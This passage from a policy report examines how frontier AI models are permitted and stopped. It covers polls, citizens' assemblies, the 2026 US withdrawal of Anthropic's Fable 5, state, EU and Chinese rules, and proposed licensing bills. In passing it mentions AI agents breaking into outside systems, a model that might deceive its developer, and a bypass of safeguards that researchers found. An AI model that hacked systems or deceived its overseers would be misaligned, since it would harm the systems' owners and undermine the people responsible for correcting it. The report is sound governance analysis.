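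Answers to questions about the danger itself are much less stable. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to escape human control. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk.

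Those answers are hard to reconcile with the public's forecasts on the 2026 panel. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, a threshold that the destruction of humanity would far exceed. Some respondents may have expected AI to destroy humanity after 2050, but those who answered "somewhat likely" were probably expressing worry rather than a probability above one half.

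People's estimates of a risk can change enormously depending on the format they answer in. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X". An authority should not use answers this unstable as evidence of how dangerous AI is.

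Polls are more useful as evidence about consent, because people are authorities on what they are willing to accept. The polls show that developers do not have the public's agreement to proceed as they are now. People's use of AI does not establish that agreement either, because using a chatbot to write an email does not mean accepting the risks of building a far more capable system. Developers could reply that people show what they want by using AI, but the YouGov poll found only that 85% of chatbot users considered chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

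Polls are less clear about who should decide. In surveys that Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. About seven in ten people in the Gallup survey wanted independent experts to test AI systems, but people who want experts to run the tests may not want them to choose how much risk is acceptable.

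Nearly all of these polls surveyed Americans, who are about 4% of the people a loss of control would affect. Opinion may differ elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but this does not measure their views on superintelligence.

### What citizens' assemblies have done

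A poll records what people think before they have considered the evidence. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members hear from experts before they make recommendations. Several governments and organisations have held such assemblies about AI.

Eleven members of the British public followed events around the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit as a "People's Panel". Their recommendations included a global body in which citizens, experts and governments would decide together how to govern AI. In 2024, 60 randomly chosen residents of Belgium spent three weekends writing a vision for AI in the European Union. The same year, 447 people in Taiwan met online in small groups to discuss false information and scam advertisements, many of them made with AI. They favoured making internet platforms responsible for such advertisements, and parliament passed a law that did so within months.

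Taiwan's case shows that deliberation can influence law quickly when a government wants an answer. Taiwan's question was much easier than whether to permit superintelligence, because people had already seen the harm and could undo a bad rule. None of the three assemblies had to decide whether a developer could train a frontier model.

### A global assembly to set the pace

In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed an assembly on frontier AI. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* said the assembly should represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore, Sorota and Tang's *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) had already argued for randomly chosen citizens.

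Companies and countries say they cannot slow down because their rivals would not. Landemore and Tang start from this problem of trust, which they compare to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will leave too.

Suppose that slowing down is worth 10 to each developer if all of them do it and 0 if any rival races, while racing is worth 6 whatever the others do. A developer should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will too. If it has one rival, which it thinks is 90% likely to slow down, it slows down. If it has five such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them slow down is only 59%, so it races, though a small increase in trust could change the outcome for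 everyone.

Landemore and Tang think trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators working inside the companies can provide some verification, but the companies hire them and choose the standards they apply, so a rival government has little reason to believe the evaluators. An assembly independent of every company and country might be more convincing.

The argument fails if racing against a cautious rival is worth more than slowing down together, say 12 instead of 6. Each side then does better by racing even when it fully trusts the other to slow down, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang reject this description because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the side that holds it. President Trump appears to disagree, since Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly's verdict would help only if its members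 could persuade leaders that they are in danger themselves.

One objection to a citizens' assembly is that ordinary people don't understand AI well enough. The Cambridge review board suggests that they could judge precautions, but not a risk that experts themselves cannot estimate. An assembly would do better with questions about values, such as how large a risk of catastrophe could be worth taking for faster medical progress. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could also set limits in advance for officials who must act quickly in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately.

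Manipulation is a more serious problem. Whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing papers can influence the result, and governments or companies could put pressure on the members. Organisers could publish all the evidence and let opposing sides choose some of the witnesses. Different organisers could also each run an assembly at the same time. If the assemblies disagreed, the result would probably depend on who had organised them. With 100 members chosen by lottery, support for a proposal could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower than among the people eligible. Those who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline, as may be the case in the AI Impacts survey.

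Technology could include more people but would create new risks. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* discusses asking the public through AI companies' own chatbots, and quotes Landemore's point that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. A company that did this would control both the questions and the conversation about its own future. Replacing citizens with AI simulations would be worse. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes the objection that simulations are no substitute for taking part. Simulated citizens also cannot consent on behalf of real ones, and they might hide disagreement, since the models in Kauk's study agreed closely with one another.

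The hardest objection to a global assembly is that it would have no power. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate assembly "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. That assembly had only one government to deal with, while a global one would have to persuade both the American and Chinese governments. In September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and China has called the American companies' talk of slowing down a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. China would also have to let organisers choose Chinese participants by lottery and let those participants speak freely.

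National parliaments could give an assembly's recommendations some force without waiting for a global agreement. Each could promise to vote on the assembly's recommended risk limit within, say, six months, and to publish its reasons for any departure from that limit. Regulators in those countries could then apply the limit when they decide on particular models. Companies elsewhere could ignore it unless they wanted to sell in those countries.

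## How governments have permitted and stopped AI models so far

Governments already make decisions about particular frontier models, although no parliament has yet set a risk limit for regulators to apply to them. In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union let developers decide whether to release a model, and mostly require them to disclose how they manage risk.

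### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a version of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The Trump administration had promised not to interfere with the industry, but it now planned to have officials examine such models before release. An early draft of the order allowed 90 days for this review. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

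The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this threshold are classified.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
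3. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The order's procedure gives officials no power to refuse a new model, and the order rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that a White House spokeswoman called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

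The review covers only hacking, so it could miss a model that deceives its developer but is not exceptionally good at hacking. The order also does not specify what happens if officials still object when the 30 days end. The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies had enough staff for the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies that had to design the procedure, had lost a third of its employees.

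### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 went only to approved partners for defensive work. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped look for weaknesses in its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

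At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The department did not publish it.

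The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Both sides agree on this but disagree about how serious the weakness was.

### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China, but never one as broad as this one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that this letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

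The department can require this kind of licence only for an export, and it is doubtful that using Fable 5 over the internet counts as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the problem, which is clearest for foreign nationals living in the United States:

1. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
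2. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology.
3. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology itself.
4. A person using Fable 5 sends a request and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code.
5. Ordinary use therefore does not look like a release.

The department could reply that access does give the technology away, because a foreign company might collect enough answers to train its own model. But its rules do not treat the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Another possible basis, which Rozenshtein mentions, is that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would be a reason to control those answers, but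 the letter covered the models as a whole. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible at first sight, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted that existing law covered it. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June over its loss of access. The department lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had settled whether they were legal.

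Export law was also a poor guide to the decision itself, because it governs who may receive a technology and has no test of whether an AI model is safe enough for the public to use.

### The two sides' accounts

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the weakness could make the model work as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that a senior official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

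Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only spoken evidence. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models reproduced the results in Amazon's report. It adds that the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders had made a similar point in an open letter. But Anthropic provided the account of those tests, and the government has not published its own evidence.

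The administration could still have been right to act before it knew how serious the weakness was. A suspension is easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than a permanent ban, and the report came from Amazon, a company with a large investment in Anthropic. But once testers can check the claim, each further day of suspension is harder to justify. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems also lost access to it.

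Critics suspected that the June order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, and the dispute was still in court. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Allies of the administration denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

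### What the procedure lacked

The government could have answered the charge of retaliation by showing that it had applied a general standard, but it had not published one. Nobody outside government knew how serious a weakness had to be before officials would act. Anthropic had no formal hearing where it could challenge the evidence, and the letter did not explain the specific concern. The order had no published end date or route of appeal. Anthropic could have sued but chose to negotiate, which HSF Kramer suggests may be faster for companies in its position.

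Written reasons would have helped the government as well, because without them outsiders can hardly tell an honest emergency decision from an act of revenge. If officials had recorded what Amazon found, how they judged its severity and why other models with the same ability were less worrying, outsiders could have checked whether those reasons applied only to Anthropic.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a model. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The company complained that the order did not come from a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

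Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how the order also affected allied governments and companies outside the United States, which had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". People in allied countries had no say in the model's release or its withdrawal.

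### GPT-5.6 and the return of Anthropic's models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model to be restricted. On 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI had planned a general launch but limited it at the White House's request, after consulting two White House offices. Sam Altman described the restriction as "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

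On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. No law had required OpenAI to wait for approval, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that officials considered uncooperative. This was de facto licensing, whereas the order against Anthropic had created an improvised legal licence requirement.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restriction on GPT-5.6 as a sign that the government was not singling out Anthropic. That seems right, since OpenAI's model was held back even though its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. The government still treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its launch. The administration can explain the difference by pointing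 out that OpenAI agreed, while Anthropic, according to Sacks, did not.

The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order ruling out a system of approvals.

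Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious weaknesses, and provide staff and computing power for government research. These measures are sensible, but Anthropic agreed to them while its best product was off the market, and another developer could not tell which of them had persuaded the department. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

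### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. According to Constantin (*The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026), they met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Within two weeks the government released 132 pages of records. They revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

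*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October people outside the process still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

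The government has good reasons to keep the framework's test questions secret, because publishing hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It could still publish the types of ability it tests for, the deadlines, the names of the deciding officials and the way to challenge a decision.

The secrecy also favours the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these companies have read the rules, while the government largely left out developers of open models. The secrecy affects customers too. In a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in its lawsuit, Legion said it had to choose within weeks which models to build on, without knowing which ones the government might suspend or why.

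Outsiders may also have lost a source of evidence about the models. In June the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### The White House accord

After a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump met technology executives on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for all AI. The one-page document is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

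The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. They also agreed to work to prevent their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). This second commitment brings the accord closer to addressing the problem of control than the June order, which dealt only with how well a model can hack. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

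On 3 December, the White House gave six companies until 31 December to form the internal safety teams and hire the outside auditors they had agreed to, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for their internal controls (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Without a standard, an auditor can report what a company does but has no agreed basis for calling it inadequate. The accord also gives nobody the power to stop a model if an audit goes badly.

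### Rules in American states, Europe and China

Other governments have written down more of their rules. Several use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rules apply. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common estimate is

training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, which is an advantage, but it measures the amount of computation rather than the danger of the resulting model.

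| System and status | Who decides on release | Trigger | Evidence required | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal practice since June 2026 | Developer, but in practice with government approval for some models | Hacking ability, at a classified threshold | Not published | Export controls |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developer | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | No power to refuse release |
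| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No power to refuse release |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Developer | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosures, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No power to refuse release |
| EU AI Act, with rules for these models enforceable since August 2026 | Developer | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Model tests, risk assessment, incident reports | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
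| China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Regulator, in practice | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment, content tests, filing | Regulator can block a launch or suspend a service |

The three state laws are similar, although New York's was originally stricter. The legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers. The Illinois law has the strongest evidence requirements. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

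The state laws also carry modest penalties. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

The EU has the strongest formal power in the table over models that developers have already released. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model exceeds, or will exceed, the threshold. It must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those serious enough to affect society as a whole, but it does not need approval before release. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict or recall the model. The developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts, and the law provided for such challenges before any dispute arose.

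The European rules also have gaps. Developers must report serious incidents, but the Act defines these only for complete AI systems and not for the models inside them, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out. A developer could argue that it doesn't have to report a given failure. Mythos also showed how much depends on where a developer offers its model. The Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had obtained access to Mythos by agreement with Anthropic, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The confirmation came nearly two months after the model's launch and two months before the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

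China comes closest to approval regulation. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must complete a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes such controls, argues that the authorities turned registration into licensing and now hold a veto over AI products. The description fits, because in practice a company cannot launch such a service until the regulator accepts its filing.

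China has nevertheless published much of the standard that companies must meet. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the listed risks concern what a model says, including political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable for offensive answers, which each do limited harm, but it would be far too high for attempts to escape control, which the tests do not cover. China's regulator therefore has a strong power to refuse models but collects little evidence about loss of control.

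### The decision to train

These governments all act mainly on release or disclosure, and none requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model.

Some rules apply earlier in a model's development. The EU's duty to notify can apply before training is finished, because a developer knows in advance how much computing power it will use. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The June executive order lets developers discuss unfinished models with the government. These measures can give officials early warning, but they don't give them the power to refuse permission.

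The laws in the table would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would not have needed anyone's permission under them to train or test the models involved, though some of the later reporting rules might have brought the attack to officials' attention sooner.

Governments can act more easily when a model is released than when it is trained, because a released model has a name, a release date and customers, while training happens out of sight. Drug and nuclear regulators nevertheless step in earlier, before companies first test a drug on people or pour a reactor's first concrete.

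### Discretion without rules

In June, the American government stopped Anthropic's frontier models within hours. This answers part of the argument that governments are too slow to make such decisions. The government could act this quickly because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

Critics from different political camps object mainly to the lack of rules. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, apparently not even the administration. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "almost vibes-based". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also warns that a president could secretly favour companies in which he or his family had invested, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics.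 These examples are hypothetical, but outsiders would have no reliable way to find out if either happened.

Approval regulation gives companies an incentive to produce better evidence, but secret standards also weaken that incentive. Suppose approval is worth 100 to a developer and an extra safety study costs 10. If the developer knows that the regulator wants the study, and the study raises its chance of approval from 50% to 90%, the study is worth 40. If the developer has to guess what the regulator wants, and the study raises the chance only to 55%, the study is worth 5. The developer will then skip it, and may do better to spend the money on lobbyists.

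Supporters of discretion can reply that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. A list of dangerous abilities written in 2024 would have missed much of what models could do two years later. That is a good argument for flexible standards, but they don't have to be secret. American nuclear regulators apply the vague test of "adequate protection" through a public procedure, and courts can overturn their decisions.

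The administration could add similar protections to its own system without waiting for Congress, by publishing its criteria and giving written reasons when it restricts a model, but a later president could drop them just as easily. The June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not go to court merely because officials had ignored the procedure.

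## Proposed licensing systems for AI and the objections to them

Congress could replace the administration's improvised system with one set by law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Other proposals range from official testing without the power to block a model to an international ban on superintelligence.

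Licensing frontier AI became a prominent idea in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, some of them from AI companies, proposed safety standards, registration and enforcement, possibly through licences to release or even develop a model. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how federal officials later came to worry more about overregulation. Altman also changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be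 disastrous for America's lead.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release a model even if it did badly in the tests. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

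OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, also separates testing from permission to deploy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but could not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants civilians in charge, whereas the White House chose the National Security Agency.

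Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter system eight days later, in its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would assess the risks of biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. A government agency could act if the developer skipped the evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer's models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

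The trigger puts most of the burden of proof on those who think a model is dangerous. If a thorough evaluation were inconclusive, the agency would have no ground to act, because the evaluation would not have found a significant risk.

Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency, such as making it sue the developer instead of imposing penalties itself, or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would protect developers from hostile officials but leave the agency powerless when a competent evaluator made an honest mistake. Suppose the evaluator and the agency's own testers would each independently miss one dangerous model in five. Letting either of them stop a model would cut the share of dangerous models that get through from 20% to 4%. But if each also wrongly rejected one safe model in ten, the share of safe models blocked would rise from 10% to 19%.

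OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to follow the rules they propose. That does not make the proposals bad, but legislators should look hardest at the clauses that ease the burden on the companies. OpenAI's blueprint would leave the company with the final say over its models and have Congress override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept a power to block its models and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals.

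### Licensing the evaluators

As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license evaluators rather than AI models. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator to report at least every six months on whether they were managing catastrophic risk well enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

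The bill defines "well enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Whether a model passes therefore depends on how much someone values faster medical progress against the chance of a disaster. A Commerce Department official would approve the evaluator's methods in advance, but the evaluator would still make that judgment, and it is a private firm paid by the developer, with no standing to accept risks for the public.

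If the evaluator found a serious weakness, it would recommend changes. The bill would fine a developer that failed to respond, but it does not clearly require the developer to make the changes. The Secretary of Commerce, rather than the evaluator, could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

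An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days and must state what would end it.
3. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
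4. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and needs a new finding each time the Secretary renews it.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been in force in June, it would have given Anthropic written reasons, the government's evidence and a hearing. But except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, so the whole 19-day suspension of Fable 5 could have passed without an ordinary court challenge.

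| Design | Who decides | At what stage | On what evidence | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developer, after official tests | Before release | Government tests with no pass mark | Ordinary court review of officials' actions |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer | Before release | CAISI's tests and recommendations | None needed, since CAISI cannot refuse |
| Anthropic's framework | Agency, or a court at its request | Mainly release, with later restrictions in extreme cases | A significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Fast court review |
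| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Development, internal use or release | An imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then a federal court |

The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, deals only with emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain situations. The department would therefore decide after a danger had appeared, and the company could usually appeal only after the shutdown. A shutdown order might limit the damage from a model that its developer could still control, but it would not stop a company from building an uncontrollable one.

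The December bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would now let the government block dangerous models, but it still sets no binding safety standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have.

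Any of these bills could still fail. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were then drafting their own bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, while OpenAI took only about two months in 2026 to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

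### Methods and assessors that do not exist yet

Many of the duties in OpenAI's blueprint depend on work nobody has finished, although the blueprint reads as if Congress could enact them together. Khan (2026) examines it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and there is no body of certified assessors to do the measuring. If Congress overrode state laws before such measures and assessors existed, it would replace working rules with ones that could not yet operate.

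Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

Under the missed-deadline rule, a model can be sold if the agency doesn't finish evaluating it in time, so the safety standard depends partly on the agency's budget. If CAISI could evaluate 12 models a year and developers submitted 20, eight could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also questions the plan to build an industry of private assessors, because government staff could test the roughly five frontier developers directly and would not depend on them for fees.

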